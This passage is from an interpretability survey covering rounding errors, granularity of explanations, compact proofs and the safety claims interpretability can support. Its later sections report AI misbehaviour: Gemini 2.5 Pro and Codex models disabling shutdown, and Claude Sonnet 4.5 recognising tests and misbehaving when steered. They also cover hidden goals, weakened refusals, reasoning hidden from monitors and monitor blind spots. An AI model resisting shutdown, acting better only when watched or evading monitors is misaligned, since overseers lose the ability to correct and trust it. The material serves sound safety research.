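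Zhou and colleagues then patched activations from the FP16 model into the quantised models. In the 4-bit model, restoring the activation at the last token of the subject's name in an early layer recovered much of the correct answer's probability. So the later layers still worked, but had received a less accurate signal. In the 2-bit model, the same patch did almost nothing. More than 30% of the inputs that switch its MLP neurons on or off had changed sign, and its most active neurons were mostly different from the original model's. A circuit found in the original model may therefore still be a reasonable guide at 4 bits, but not at 2 bits with this quantisation method.

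Zhou and colleagues also cite research in which quantisation weakened a model's refusals or brought back knowledge that developers had trained it to forget. This could happen if the safety training changed many weights by less than one rounding step. Evidence that such training worked in the original model is therefore not enough to show that it still works in a quantised copy.

### Rounding errors that shape training

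Rounding also affects the gradients, which determine how training changes the weights. In *Why Low-Precision Transformer Training Fails*, Qiu and Yao (2025) studied GPT-2 models whose loss exploded after thousands of steps in BF16. The models used FlashAttention, a widely used fast method for computing attention.

FlashAttention first scales the attention weights so that the largest is exactly 1. Qiu and Yao traced the explosion to cases where several tokens tied for the largest weight and the numbers they contributed were mostly negative. Rounding their sum then tended to make it more negative. In one example, a sum of about −4.704 became −4.719. These errors pushed the model's weights in a similar direction over successive training steps, so they accumulated instead of cancelling. Keeping every attention weight below 1 before the sum prevented the explosion. Qiu and Yao suggest that attention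 sinks make weights of exactly 1 more likely.

It is uncertain how far this finding applies to standard software. In *One QK Channel, Many Sources*, Xie, Xie and colleagues (2026) reproduced the collapse with code based on Qiu and Yao's and traced it to running totals that this code keeps in BF16. Standard versions of FlashAttention keep these totals in FP32. All six runs with BF16 totals collapsed, while neither of the two runs with FP32 totals did in the time tested.

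A second failure occurred in standard software. Chen, Dong and colleagues (2026), in *Broken Symmetry in BF16 Attention*, trained a model with 450 million parameters using FlashAttention-3. Training looked healthy for 25 billion tokens, and then the gradients grew a thousandfold. Recomputing the attention gradients in just two layers in FP32 removed almost all of the excess.

Part of the error came from the forward pass, where a fix was already known. The rest came from rounding the gradients of the attention scores. Let *g*<sub>j</sub> be the gradient for the score of key *k*<sub>j</sub>, and α a fixed scale. The gradient for the query is

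$$dq = \alpha \sum_j g_j k_j, \qquad \text{where } \sum_j g_j = 0$$

The *g* values sum to zero because adding the same amount to every score doesn't change the softmax, so a large part shared by all the keys cancels out. Rounding each *g* to BF16 can leave a small nonzero sum, and then the shared part no longer cancels.

Chen and colleagues give an example with four keys whose first coordinates are all 65,536. With η = 3/1024, the *g* values are 1 + η, −1, −η and 0, which sum to zero, so the first coordinate of *dq* should be zero. But BF16 rounds 1 + η to 1, so the sum becomes −η. With α = 1/8, the first coordinate is then −(1/8) × (3/1024) × 65,536 = −24.

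The error matters most when attention is nearly one-hot, with almost all of it on a single token. Small changes in the scores then barely affect the output, so the true gradient is close to zero. The error doesn't shrink with it, because it is proportional to the average key, which is almost the same as that token's key and may be very large. In these runs the error also made queries and keys larger, which sharpened the attention and increased the error further.

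The researchers compared several versions of the same training run after 33.6 billion tokens. The table describes the worst affected layer:

| Version | Typical size of attention scores | Queries with over 99.9% of attention on one token |
|---|---|---|
| Standard FlashAttention-3 | 51,057 | 99.4% |
| With the known forward-pass fix | 49,158 | 99.6% |
| With a correction that restores the zero sum | 7 | 0% |
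| Attention computed in FP32 | 7 | 0% |

The run in the second row finished without a blow-up, and its loss was only 0.01 to 0.02 higher than with FP32 attention. Someone studying the finished model would find a layer in which nearly every query attends to a single token, and might look for the purpose of this pattern. But the pattern didn't appear when the same model trained with accurate gradients, so rounding seems to have caused it. This result comes from one small model and doesn't show that attention sinks in general come from rounding.

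### Is rounding just noise?

One could object that rounding differences are noise, which a good explanation should ignore. An explanation that changed whenever someone used a different GPU would be too specific, like saying that a bird trained to peck at red pecked because the target was crimson.

For most single tokens, the objection is right. A margin of 5.7 between the top two logits is more than 200 times the typical change in a logit between formats. 8-bit rounding also left nearly all features intact, and most programs that the model wrote differently still worked the same way.

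The objection is weaker for long outputs, because one changed token can alter everything after it. For TinyLlama, 59% of outputs diverged over at most 256 tokens, which implies a rate of at least 0.35% per token. If that rate stayed constant, 97% of 1,000-token outputs would diverge. An explanation of one long chain of reasoning may therefore describe text that the model would not have produced on other hardware.

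It also fails for near-ties. Suppose a model is almost equally likely to begin its reply with a refusal or an answer. Rounding could decide which one a user gets, so an explanation that predicts a refusal is too confident, even if the model refused in the test. Predicting the margin between the two would be better. Near-ties may be more common in attacks than in ordinary use, since someone who keeps adjusting a prompt until the model stops refusing is likely to pass through them.

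Rounding error doesn't always average out like random noise, so its size alone is not enough to show that it is harmless. Xie and colleagues injected controlled errors into the gradients during training. With the natural error, whose sign tended to persist from step to step, all five runs collapsed. When they randomised the signs but kept the size the same, none of four runs collapsed, and neither did either of two runs with random noise of equal size.

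### What a patching result should report

Patching is sensitive to rounding because it often measures small differences. In *PAHQ*, Wang, Yang and colleagues (2025) tried to speed up the circuit search ACDC by running GPT-2 in an 8-bit format. They scored how well the search separated connections inside a reference circuit from those outside it, where 1 is perfect and 0.5 is guessing. On the indirect object task, the score fell from 0.98 to 0.53, but it recovered to 0.96 when they kept only the attention head under test in FP32 and ran the rest in lower precision.

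The reason is the same as in the example with 256. This 8-bit format has 3 fraction bits, so its values between 8 and 16 are 1 apart. Suppose a coordinate of the residual stream is 8, and patching a head changes the head's contribution from 0.1 to 0.4. Both sums round to 8, so the patch seems to have no effect. In BF16, the same thing would happen if the coordinate were 128. BF16 is therefore much safer than 8 bits, but it could still hide small effects on large coordinates.

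Researchers reporting a patching result should state the format of the weights, activations and arithmetic, as well as the GPU type, batch size and software. Du and colleagues likewise recommend recording the format and the GPU software settings. FP32 seems the best choice for measuring small effects. But if the claim is about a model that people use in BF16 or at 4 bits, researchers should repeat the main interventions in that format.

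Researchers should also report how much the measurement changes without any patch, for example when only the number format or batch size differs. In TinyLlama, switching between BF16 and FP16 would typically change the gap between two logits by about 0.037. For comparison, a head could pass the minimality test for the indirect object circuit if it changed the logit gap by 1% of 3.56, or about 0.036. This comparison is rough because that circuit is in a different model and averaging over many prompts reduces random error. Still, an effect no larger than the change from switching formats is weak evidence that the component matters.

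## When a coarser explanation is the better one

Explanations of neural networks can often ignore rounding and many other details. Researchers usually leave details out because nobody can read billions of numbers. Some philosophers of science argue that a coarse explanation can be better than a detailed one even when both are available.

### Proportionality

Yablo's pigeon, Sophie, pecks at red targets and no others. Suppose she pecks at a scarlet one. We could say she pecked because the target was scarlet, because it was red, or because it was coloured. Yablo prefers "red" because he thinks a cause should be proportional to its effect, which makes "scarlet" too narrow and "coloured" too broad.

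In *Proportionality* (2021), the philosopher James Woodward argues that these are different kinds of mistake. "Coloured" is false, since it implies that Sophie would peck at a blue target. "Scarlet" leaves out that she would also have pecked at other reds. Woodward treats omission as a matter of degree, partly because of an example from the philosophers Shapiro and Sober. Suppose a rule gives Y = 6 when X is either 3 or 22. "X = 3 caused Y = 6" is more specific than necessary, but it would be odd to call it false.

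Proportionality doesn't always favour fewer distinctions. Kinney and Lombrozo, in *Going Against the Grain of Proportionality*, describe a dial with ten positions, five of which turn a light on. On Woodward's account, giving the dial's exact position is as proportional as saying only whether it is in an "on" or "off" position, because either description lets someone predict and control the light.

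Woodward (2018) argues in *Explanatory Autonomy* that an explanation has to display what an outcome depends on, not just imply it. Richard Feynman, for example, helped create the theory that describes electrons, but in the 1950s he said that he didn't understand why superconductivity occurs. A complete list of a network's weights and operations likewise implies what would happen after any change. Networks are a less clear case than superconductivity, because anyone who has the weights can make a change and run the model. But each run shows the effect of only one change, and a long list of results doesn't show the pattern, just as a list of shades doesn't show that Sophie pecks at red.

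### Testing whether a detail matters

Woodward, in *Downward Causation and Levels*, gives a condition for ignoring detail, which he calls conditional independence or irrelevance. Let *X* be a detailed variable, *Z* a coarser summary of it, and *Y* the effect. The extra detail in *X* is irrelevant to *Y* if changing *X* makes no difference as long as *Z* stays the same:

$$Z(x) = Z(x') \;\Rightarrow\; Y_{X \leftarrow x} = Y_{X \leftarrow x'}$$

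The subscript means that someone sets *X* to that value. For a gas in a sealed box, *X* could be the motion of every molecule, *Z* the temperature and *Y* the pressure. Many arrangements of molecules have the same temperature, and almost all of them produce the same pressure.

Researchers can run this test on a network. Take the claim that a head's output in GPT-2's year circuit "means 32":

1. Choose the effect, such as the probability difference between right and wrong years.
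2. Collect prompts with the same start year but different wording, such as a war and a siege that both began in 1732.
3. Run one prompt, but replace the head's output with its output on another prompt from this group. The probability difference should change no more than it would from rounding.
4. Replace it with the head's output on a prompt with a different start year. The probability difference should now change. Otherwise, the head may have passed step 3 only because it has no effect.

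The procedure resembles causal scrubbing. Its result applies only to the chosen effect. For example, the head's output might also carry the information that the text is about a war, which doesn't matter for the year but could matter for the next sentence. Woodward also allows exceptions, as long as almost all the detailed versions of *Z* have the same effect. This is safe for a gas, where exceptions almost never occur, but less safe for a language model, because people who want the model to misbehave can search for exceptions.

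### Effective information

Hoel (2016), in *When the map is better than the territory*, makes a bolder claim, that a coarse description can contain more causal information than a complete one. To measure this, he imagines setting a system to each of its *n* states equally often and recording which state comes next. Effective information (EI) is the average KL divergence between the results of setting one state and the results averaged over all states:

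$$EI = \frac{1}{n} \sum_{i=1}^{n} D_{\text{KL}}\Big(P(\text{next} \mid \text{set to } s_i)\,\Big\|\,P(\text{next})\Big)$$

With base-2 logarithms, the answer is in bits. It is highest when every state leads reliably to a different one.

Suppose a system has four states. If it is in any of the first three, it moves to each of those three with probability 1/3. If it is in the fourth, it stays there.

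If all four starting states are equally likely, so are all four next states. Setting the system to any of the first three states rules out one next state, which gives log₂(4/3), or 0.415 bits, of information. Setting it to the fourth rules out three, which gives 2 bits. The average is (3 × 0.415 + 2) / 4 = 0.81 bits.

We can treat the first three states as a single state, A, and call the fourth B. Each state then always leads to itself. If the experimenter sets each half the time, EI is 1 bit. The coarse description has fewer states, but the starting state now completely determines the next one. With 999 mixing states instead of three, EI would be only 0.01 bits at the fine level and still 1 bit at the coarse level. Hoel calls this kind of gain in EI causal emergence.

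The computer scientist Scott Aaronson, in *Higher-level causation exists (but I wish it didn’t)*, objects that the gain comes from using different distributions of interventions at the two levels. Someone who sets each of the four states equally often sets A three quarters of the time, but the coarse calculation sets A only half the time. If both levels use the same distribution, the gain disappears:

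| Interventions | EI, four states | EI, A and B |
|---|---|---|
| Each of the four states a quarter of the time | 0.81 bits | 0.81 bits |
| A half the time (each of its states a sixth), B half the time | 1 bit | 1 bit |

The fine description can never do worse in such a comparison, because anyone who knows the exact state also knows whether it belongs to A.

In *a primer on causal emergence*, Hoel replies that Aaronson misunderstood the theory, and compares uniform interventions to a randomised A/B test, which deliberately ignores how often each option occurs naturally. That is a good reason to use uniform interventions at one level, but it doesn't explain why results from different experiments should be comparable.

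*Causal Emergence* (2022), a critical assessment of Hoel's account, adds that the account's coarse interventions can be ambiguous. Setting a system to a coarse state A means averaging over the finer states grouped in A. Suppose A groups two equally weighted states, and a model refuses a request 90% of the time in one and 10% of the time in the other. The average is 50%, which is wrong for both. Woodward's condition would rule out this grouping.

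Hoel has since revised the theory in *Causal Emergence 2.0* (2025), which says the original version was incomplete because it relied on effective information, but argues that this measure underestimates emergence. Dewhurst (2020), in *Causal Emergence and Real Patterns*, accepts only the weaker conclusion that a coarse description can be more informative to us, even though there is no additional causal power at that level. This weaker conclusion is enough for interpretability. But when the interventions match, a coarse description can at best tie with the finer one on effective information, so that measure alone is a poor reason to prefer features to neurons.

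### Detail that is worth paying for

People also ignore details that make a difference. Kinney and Lombrozo imagine that one brand of cigarettes causes slightly more lung cancer than the others. Distinguishing between brands would improve predictions, but someone who is only deciding whether to smoke has no reason to consider the brand.

Kinney (2019), in *The problem of granularity for scientific explanation*, therefore makes the best level of detail depend on who needs the explanation and what they have to decide. His account uses the value of information, which is how much better someone can expect to do by learning a variable before acting. For a variable *C*, an action *a* and a payoff *u* that depends on the action and the effect *E*:

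$$V(C) = \sum_c P(c)\, \max_a \mathbb{E}\,[u(a, E) \mid c] \;-\; \max_a \mathbb{E}\,[u(a, E)]$$

A coarser version of *C* is good enough if its value is just as high.

Suppose a network has three equally common internal states, in which its answers are wrong 1%, 30% and 40% of the time. A reviewer can accept an answer or check it, and accepting a wrong answer costs $10. If a check costs $1, the reviewer should check answers in both the 30% and 40% states, so an explanation can merge them. If a check costs $3.50, the explanation should keep the two states separate, because accepting an answer has an expected cost of $3 in the 30% state, where the reviewer should accept, and $4 in the 40% state, where the reviewer should check.

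| Cost of a check | Value of knowing the exact state | Value if the 30% and 40% states are merged |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.30 | 0.30 |
| 3.5 | 0.17 | 0 |

Woodward doesn't want proportionality to depend on people's interests. Kinney and Lombrozo doubt that anyone can separate subjective from objective reasons for tolerating a loss of information. Their view seems more useful for neural networks, since people usually want an explanation to serve some purpose. But it relies on the decision-maker's beliefs, so a reviewer who is certain that a dangerous state never occurs will see no value in distinguishing it from other states. An explanation made for one decision can also be too coarse for another, as happens here when checks become more expensive.

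### Stating the precision of an explanation

In *Dmitry’s Koan*, Dmitry Vaintrob argues that there is "only interpreting a neural network at a given scale of precision", so researchers should state the scale. At the coarse extreme, simple statistics about sequences of three or four tokens account for most of the improvement in loss between a Llama model with random weights and the trained one, but nobody would say that they explain Llama. At the fine extreme, an explanation would have to cover every accident of training, including noise in the data and the random starting weights.

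Explaining everything that improves the loss would be too demanding, because networks memorise individual examples. Explaining only what improves the loss on test data would still include some of this memorisation. Vaintrob imagines a quotation from obscure fan fiction that fans have shared a few dozen times, so that it appears in both the training data and the test data. A circuit that memorised the quotation would improve the test loss, but most explanations could reasonably leave that circuit out.

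He proposes making the model slightly worse on purpose. The researcher chooses a higher loss and uses an algorithm that combines gradient steps with random noise to find nearby weights with that loss. This should remove circuits that need a lot of information but barely improve predictions, while keeping more general ones. Repeating an interpretability experiment on the degraded model then shows whether the original result holds at that precision.

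Vaintrob suggests experiments but doesn't report any, and he is unsure that loss is the best measure. Loss would be a bad measure for a rare, dangerous behaviour, because such a behaviour hardly affects it and so could be among the first things to disappear.

An explanation should also state which inputs it covers. *Subsets and quotients in interpretability* contrasts explaining part of a network fully with describing the whole network roughly, and compares the first to a chapter of a book and the second to a summary. The indirect object circuit is like a chapter, since it covers one kind of sentence in detail but doesn't explain what the network does with any other input. "Early layers of an image classifier detect curves, and later layers combine them into objects" is more like a summary, since it applies to every image but doesn't predict any output exactly.

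### Turning an explanation into a proof

Gross, Agrawal and colleagues (2024), in *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability*, measure what an explanation loses by using it to prove a lower bound *b* on a model's accuracy:

$$\mathbb{E}_{x \sim \mathcal{D}}\,[\,\text{model is right on } x\,] \ge b$$

One way to evaluate an explanation is to use it to write a program that reads the model's weights and outputs a number *b*, and then prove that *b* never exceeds the model's true accuracy, whatever the weights are. The full proof is roughly as long as the number of arithmetic operations the program performs, and the bound's tightness is *b* divided by the true accuracy. Running the model on every input gives a perfect bound without any understanding, but takes a huge amount of computing. A bound of zero takes no computing but is useless. A good explanation should allow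 a high bound to be proved with little computing. *Evaluating Explanations* (Ayonrinde and Jaburi, 2025) recommends the method because it favors explanations that are both accurate and simple.

A wrong explanation can produce a low bound but not a false one. This is a major advantage over interchange interventions, where a bad alignment map can give a wrong explanation a perfect score.

Gross and colleagues trained 151 small transformers on max-of-K, in which the model reads K numbers and outputs the largest. The main experiments used four numbers from 0 to 63. The models had one attention head and no MLPs, and they averaged 99.92% accuracy. The head attends more to larger numbers and copies what it attends to. Increasing a number by 1 multiplies its attention weight by about 3.4. If the input is one 50 and three 40s, the 50 gets almost all the attention, but if the other three are 49s, it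 gets only about 53%.

The brute-force proof runs the model on all 64⁴ sequences, or about 16.8 million. Shorter proofs use more of the explanation:

- **The cubic proof** uses the fact that the head outputs a weighted average. Keep the largest number and the last number fixed. If the model is right when all the other numbers are 10, and right when they are all 30, then it is also right on a mixture of 10s and 30s. The program therefore only needs to consider sequences with up to three different numbers. It also assumes the worst possible order.
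- **Subcubic proofs** avoid checking every combination of three numbers. They use the finding that attention depends almost entirely on the size of the number the head attends to, and hardly at all on the last number in the sequence. The program calculates some parts of the model separately and assumes the worst about each.

Adding the worst cases of separate parts can give a bound that is much too low. Suppose the right answer's lead is the sum of two parts. The parts are 0 and 10 for some inputs and 10 and 0 for others, and the second part also varies by up to 1 in either direction. The lead is then never below 9, but adding the lowest value of each part gives 0 + (−1) = −1, which doesn't prove that the model is right. Gross and colleagues solve this by moving the second part's average for each group of inputs into the first part. The first part is then always 10 and the second is at least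 −1, so the bound is 9.

| Proof | Operations (approximate) | Certified accuracy | Unexplained dimensions (approximate) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Brute force | 141 trillion | 99.9% | 1.1 billion |
| Cubic | 34 million | 95.3% | 16,000 |
| Subcubic | 2 million | 70.2% | 8,000 |
| Subcubic, without moving the average | 2 million | 34.9% | 8,000 |

The last column shows how many numbers someone would still need to measure to describe the model's behaviour fully, if the explanation's assumptions are right. The cubic proof offers the best trade-off between length and the bound it certifies. It is about four million times shorter than the brute-force proof, and its bound is less than 5 percentage points lower. Making the proof another 16 times shorter lowers the bound by another 25 points.

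The bounds from shorter proofs were lower partly because the explanation was only approximately true. Gross and colleagues compared models using proofs of the same type, in which attention depends on a single "size" direction. The bound tended to be higher when a model's attention was closer to this description. Proof length and tightness can therefore help to grade an explanation, at least for a model this small.

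A short proof may still be hard for a person to understand, however. In *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability* (2025), Ayonrinde and Jaburi point out that a zip file is shorter than the original file but not obviously easier to understand. Gross and colleagues learned from their proofs that one part of the model barely depends on the last number, but they say the proofs gave no qualitatively new insights.

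### Why small errors add up

A proof is stricter than ordinary ablation because it has to allow for whichever values of the unexplained parts would do the most damage. When Gross and colleagues zeroed the part of the attention calculation that depends on the order of the numbers, average accuracy stayed at 99.9%, but a proof still has to rule out every way that part might cause an error.

The difference between the typical and worst-case effect of the unexplained parts grows quickly with their number. Suppose 100 parts each change the right answer's lead by 0.01, up or down. If the signs are random, most of the changes cancel and the total is typically around 0.1. In the worst case it is 1. With a lead of 0.5, the model would almost always be right, but a proof that has to cover the worst case would fail.

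This happened in the max-of-K models. These models have a direct path from the last number to the output, besides the attention head, and it contributes very little to their answers. One proof approximated this path and certified 63.3% accuracy. With a cruder bound on the approximation error, it certified 0.0003%. Gross and colleagues also tried approximating each of the matrices that are multiplied to produce the attention scores. The worst-case error for the product was orders of magnitude larger than the actual error, so the bound was useless.

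They call this the problem of compounding structureless errors. They worry that even when small errors cancel in a particular network, there may be no short reason why. If so, better explanations alone won't solve the problem. They suggest replacing worst-case bounds with estimates of what typically happens. In the example with 100 parts, that would mean using 0.1 instead of 1. The result would no longer be a proof, and it could be badly wrong if the errors tended to have the same sign, as some rounding errors do during training.

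### Proofs for larger models

Gross and colleagues had to write their proof strategies by hand for one task. *Interactions between crosscoder features* (2026) describes a way to build proofs from a crosscoder, which resembles an SAE but uses one set of features to reconstruct activations at many layers. The same procedure could work for any model that has a crosscoder. The paper also cites a 2025 study of networks that learned group operations, such as modular addition, in which a more detailed explanation gave a tighter bound at the same proof length.

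The crosscoder proof bounds the reconstruction error one layer at a time:

$$\varepsilon_l \le K_l\, \varepsilon_{l-1} + \delta_l$$

Here *ε* is the error bound, *K* is the most that a layer can amplify a difference in its input, and *δ* is the new error from using the features at one layer to predict the next. If *K* is 2 and *δ* is 0.01 at every layer, the bound is 0.01 after one layer and about 10.2 after ten. These worst-case errors multiply when researchers stack descriptions, whereas average abstraction errors at most add up. The resulting bounds on performance are still vacuous for whole models, but not within a single MLP layer.

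Some of the new error comes from several features affecting the same neuron. To reduce this error, the researchers trained crosscoders on a 33-million-parameter model that writes simple stories, with a penalty on all but the strongest feature at each neuron. The strongest feature's average share of the total rose from 30% to 60% with almost no increase in reconstruction error. In a middle layer, keeping only the strongest feature at each neuron preserved 63% of the loss that the full reconstruction recovered, compared with 10% for an ordinary crosscoder. A stronger penalty halved the full reconstruction's score.

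The trade-off between concentration and reconstruction error looked similar in Pythia models across three orders of magnitude in size. This is encouraging for proofs about single layers, but it doesn't show that the bounds will remain useful when combined across a whole model, where the errors multiply.

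## Which safety claims each level of detail can support

Nobody can yet prove that a large language model is safe by explaining how it works, but many safety claims need much less than a proof. A researcher can show that a model uses a certain representation with one convincing example, but showing that it has no dangerous mechanism requires accounting for everything the model might do. An explanation that leaves out most of the network can therefore be good evidence for the first claim but almost worthless for the second.

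### Five kinds of claim

Suppose a developer suspects that a model can tell when someone is testing it. The developer might claim that the model represents being tested and uses that representation, that the representation caused a particular refusal, or that a monitor can detect it. The developer might also make the stronger claim that the model has no mechanism for behaving worse outside tests, or that no input makes it cause harm.

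| Claim | Description that can be enough | Usually harmless to omit | Fatal to omit |
|---|---|---|---|
| The model represents X and uses it | One direction or a few neurons | The rest of the network | A second variable mixed into the same direction |
| X caused this incident | A short causal story, tested on the incident itself | What the model does on other inputs | Another cause that would have been enough alone |
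| A monitor will catch most cases of X | A classifier that reads one layer | How the model computes X | Kinds of cases missing from the test data; later changes to the model |
| The model has no mechanism for X | An account of every part that could produce X | Detail that cannot affect X | Backups, inactive parts and any unexplained remainder |
| No input triggers harm | A bound that covers every input | Differences too small to lead to harm on any input | A single rare input; rounding at a near-tie |

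The last two claims differ because a model can cause harm without a special mechanism for doing so. For example, it might follow a reasonable instruction from someone who has hidden their reason for giving it.

The first claim requires evidence both that X is present and that the model uses it. Hu and colleagues compare this with human vision. Researchers can read an object's category from activity across much of the visual system, but only some of that activity predicts how people classify the object.

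### Evaluation awareness in Claude Sonnet 4.5

Before releasing Claude Sonnet 4.5 in 2025, Anthropic gave it 100 invented scenarios in which it could do something unethical, such as deleting evidence of its own misconduct. According to the *Claude Sonnet 4.5 system card*, the model took no misaligned action in any of them. But more than 80% of the time it remarked that the scenario looked like a test, so it might have behaved differently if it had believed the situation was real.

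The researchers chose 14 directions in activation space that might represent this awareness. Ten were SAE features, with labels such as "fake or suspicious content" and "living in a simulation or dream". The other four came from pairs of prompts. For one of these, the researchers took the activations at the end of "The following is a fictional scenario." and subtracted the activations at the end of the same sentence with "real" in place of "fictional". They then reran the tests while pushing the activations away from one direction at a time, at every token:

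$$h_{\text{new}} = h - \alpha v$$

Here *v* is the direction and α is the strength of the push. Inhibiting any of the 14 directions made the model mention tests less often in the 100 scenarios, and inhibiting some of them also made it misbehave. The researchers repeated the experiment on two other sets of tests:

| Test | Model mentioned a test | Misaligned actions, normal model | Highest rate with a direction inhibited | Older Claude Sonnet 4 |
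|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 invented scenarios | over 80% | 0% | 8–9% | about 11% |
| 50 research sabotage prompts | 100% | 0% | a few percent | over 40% |
| Financial crimes | 10% | 0% | 0% | not reported |

When the researchers pushed along ten random SAE features with the same strength, the model took no misaligned actions in the 100 scenarios, so the effect doesn't come from just any disturbance. Its size is less certain, because the 8–9% is the highest of 14 results, at strengths the researchers had tuned to make effects visible. Most directions produced misaligned actions in at most five of the 100 scenarios.

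Anthropic also could not rule out that some directions combine awareness of tests with a tendency to behave well. Inhibiting such a direction would make the model less ethical whether or not it had noticed the test. This combination is less likely in the four contrastive directions, because the prompts used to derive them don't mention good or bad behaviour, but a direction can still have effects that its label doesn't describe.

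A sudden intervention can also disrupt parts of a system that don't normally depend on the target. Hu and colleagues describe how silencing a brain region in zebra finches immediately disrupts singing, although birds with permanent damage to that region recover. Steering may have similarly impaired the model's reasoning in one of Anthropic's examples, where the model deleted incriminating files without reasoning aloud about it.

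The researchers therefore checked whether the features mattered when they didn't intervene on the model. They collected ten responses from an earlier version of the model to each of the 100 prompts. Among responses that didn't mention a test, the activity of four SAE features predicted slightly better than chance which ones were misaligned. Together with the steering results, this is fairly good evidence, obtained without a circuit, that the model represented something like "this is a test" and that its good behaviour partly depended on it.

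The experiment doesn't show how often the model would misbehave in real use. In *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*, Nanda, Engels and colleagues (2025) write that it revealed a misalignment rate of roughly 8%, but that is the rate for an altered model in invented scenarios. They also write that the model deliberately chose the most ethical action in order to pass. Anthropic points out that recognising a test might instead remind a model of its ethical principles. Deciding between these explanations would take a more detailed description of what happens between recognising the test and choosing an action.

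Anthropic published less about its next small model, Claude Haiku 4.5. In a passage Willison quotes, the company declined to report full results from a similar set of tests. The model often said it was being tested, and the tests were all variations on three scenarios.

### Explaining a single incident

An explanation of one incident can be very coarse and still be right. Nanda and colleagues investigated why Gemini 2.5 Pro sometimes resisted shutdown. The model was solving maths problems one at a time. Its instructions warned that it would shut down if it asked for another problem, but it could disable the shutdown script on the computer. It sometimes did so even after the user had asked it to allow the shutdown.

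The researchers first read the model's written reasoning, which suggested confusion about whether finishing the problems or allowing the shutdown took priority. They then changed the prompt to give shutdown absolute precedence, and the model always complied. This one-sentence explanation mentions no neurons, but it predicted what would change the behaviour.

The result applies only to this model and setting. Palisade, a research group, found that some of OpenAI's Codex models occasionally resisted shutdown even with the clearer instruction. The experiment also doesn't show that confusion was the only cause, because Gemini might have had a mild tendency to keep working that mattered only when its instructions conflicted.

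This approach depends on a model writing down the reasoning that matters, and models are becoming less reliable at doing so. *Interpretability team priorities update* (Lindsey, 2026) reports that Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning. OpenAI has also reported that GPT-6 Astra's reasoning is harder to monitor than GPT-5.6 Sol's. There are also more serious incidents to explain, including cyberattacks by AI systems on real people and attempts to cover up forbidden actions. If the written reasoning omits the cause of an incident, investigators will have to look for it in the activations.

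Because rounding can decide a near-tie, investigators should also keep the full text of the run, the number format and details of the hardware.

### Sparse autoencoders against simple probes

A monitor doesn't need to explain anything if it reliably flags the right cases. The simplest kind is a linear probe, which computes a score from an activation *h* and raises an alarm if the score is high enough:

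$$\text{score} = w \cdot h + b$$

Researchers train the weights *w* and the constant *b* on labelled examples. They can also train a probe on a few SAE latents instead of on *h*. Google DeepMind's interpretability team spent much of 2024 on SAEs and expected this kind of probe to work better on unfamiliar inputs, because a person can read which concepts it uses. Nanda and colleagues say this prediction was mostly false. SAEs did worse than a simple baseline when the team tried to detect harmful intent in users' messages, according to AI Frontiers' *The Misguided Quest for Mechanistic AI Interpretability* (2025). They also did poorly at making models forget specific knowledge. In March 2025, the team announced that it was giving SAEs lower priority.

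One likely reason is that a linear probe can use everything in *h*, while a probe on an SAE's latents can't use the reconstruction error. In the earlier example where 1% of the variance determined whether a model refused, a linear probe could learn to detect the refusal, but a probe on the SAE's latents couldn't. However, Nanda and colleagues cite a study of detecting personal information in which SAEs seemed better overall, though not on English text alone.

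SAEs are more useful when researchers don't know what they are looking for. In his talk *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability*, Nanda called them "pretty great" for suggesting hypotheses, but said they do worse than probes and steering vectors when the concept is already known. In an auditing exercise, for example, Marks and colleagues trained a hidden goal into a model and asked other teams to find it. *paper highlights march 25*, a research digest, reports that a team with access only to the model's ordinary interface failed. In a later comparison of eight techniques, analysing SAE features and searching the training data were the most effective.

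That test was easier than a real audit because the training data included obviously suspicious documents. Nanda and colleagues note that some of the solutions amounted to elaborate searches for those documents.

A monitor is easy to score, unlike most explanations. If it flags 180 of 200 realistic harmful cases, its true catch rate on such cases is probably between 85% and 94%. The false alarm rate also matters. If one conversation in 10,000 is harmful, and the monitor catches 90% of those but wrongly flags 1% of the rest, then in 100,000 conversations it will raise 9 correct alarms and about 1,000 false ones.

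The main danger is that the test cases don't resemble the real ones. Nanda and colleagues imagine a lie detector that recognises only explicit admissions such as "I should lie now". It could do very well on a benchmark but still miss a model that lies strategically. A monitor can also stop working after the developer retrains or quantises the model.

According to Wiblin's summary of a July 2025 interview, Nanda thinks a monitor that picked up 90% of a model's concepts 90% of the time, or 81% overall, would still help as long as other techniques filled the gaps. Two monitors that each caught 81% of cases would together miss 3.6% if their errors were independent. But two monitors that read the same activations will probably fail on the same unusual inputs, so a second monitor of a different kind should help more.

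### Why absence is the hardest claim

A clean set of tests puts a limit on how often a model fails. If the true failure rate is *p*, the chance of passing *n* independent tests is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. The highest rate that still has a 5% chance of producing no failures is the 95% upper bound:

$$(1-p)^n = 0.05 \quad\Rightarrow\quad p = 1 - 0.05^{1/n} \approx \frac{-\ln 0.05}{n} \approx \frac{3}{n}$$

| Tests without a failure | 95% upper bound on the failure rate | Chance of missing a one-in-a-million trigger |
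|---|---|---|
| 100 | 3% | 99.99% |
| 10,000 | 300 in a million | 99% |
| 1,000,000 | 3 in a million | 37% |
| 3,000,000 | 1 in a million | 5% |

A model can pass 10,000 tests and still have a failure that occurs once in a million conversations. In a service with 100 million conversations a day, that failure would occur about 100 times a day.

The bound also holds only if the tests are a random sample of what the model will encounter. Claude Sonnet 4.5's 100 clean scenarios support a bound of 3% for scenarios of that kind, but not for situations that the model treats as real. An average rate is also hardly relevant if attackers choose the inputs, because someone who knows the trigger can use it every time.

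Interpretability may offer a way around this, because a mechanism has to exist somewhere in the network even if no test activates it. This is one of the best arguments for studying networks in detail. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, argued in a 2025 essay that developers struggle to rule out harmful behaviour because they don't understand the mechanisms inside their models.

To rule out a mechanism in this way, however, the explanation has to cover every place the mechanism could be. Suppose an explanation is badly wrong about one prompt in a million, adding 10 to the loss on that prompt. The average loss then rises by only 0.00001. The simplified language model that Bushnaq and colleagues built by splitting up weights had a loss 0.23 higher than the original, which is 23,000 times that increase. Failure to capture a rare trigger could easily account for part of a gap that large.

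A small remainder would not settle the matter either if researchers measured it only on ordinary text. A dangerous mechanism might do nothing on such text, so ablating it would leave the output unchanged, as if it were irrelevant.

The same tool can therefore give strong evidence that a property is present but only weak evidence that it is absent. In the auditing exercise, finding the hidden goal established that it was there, but one team failed to find it even though it was there. Auditors can make a negative result more informative by planting several hidden goals and reporting how many they find, though a goal that arises naturally may be harder to find than a planted one.

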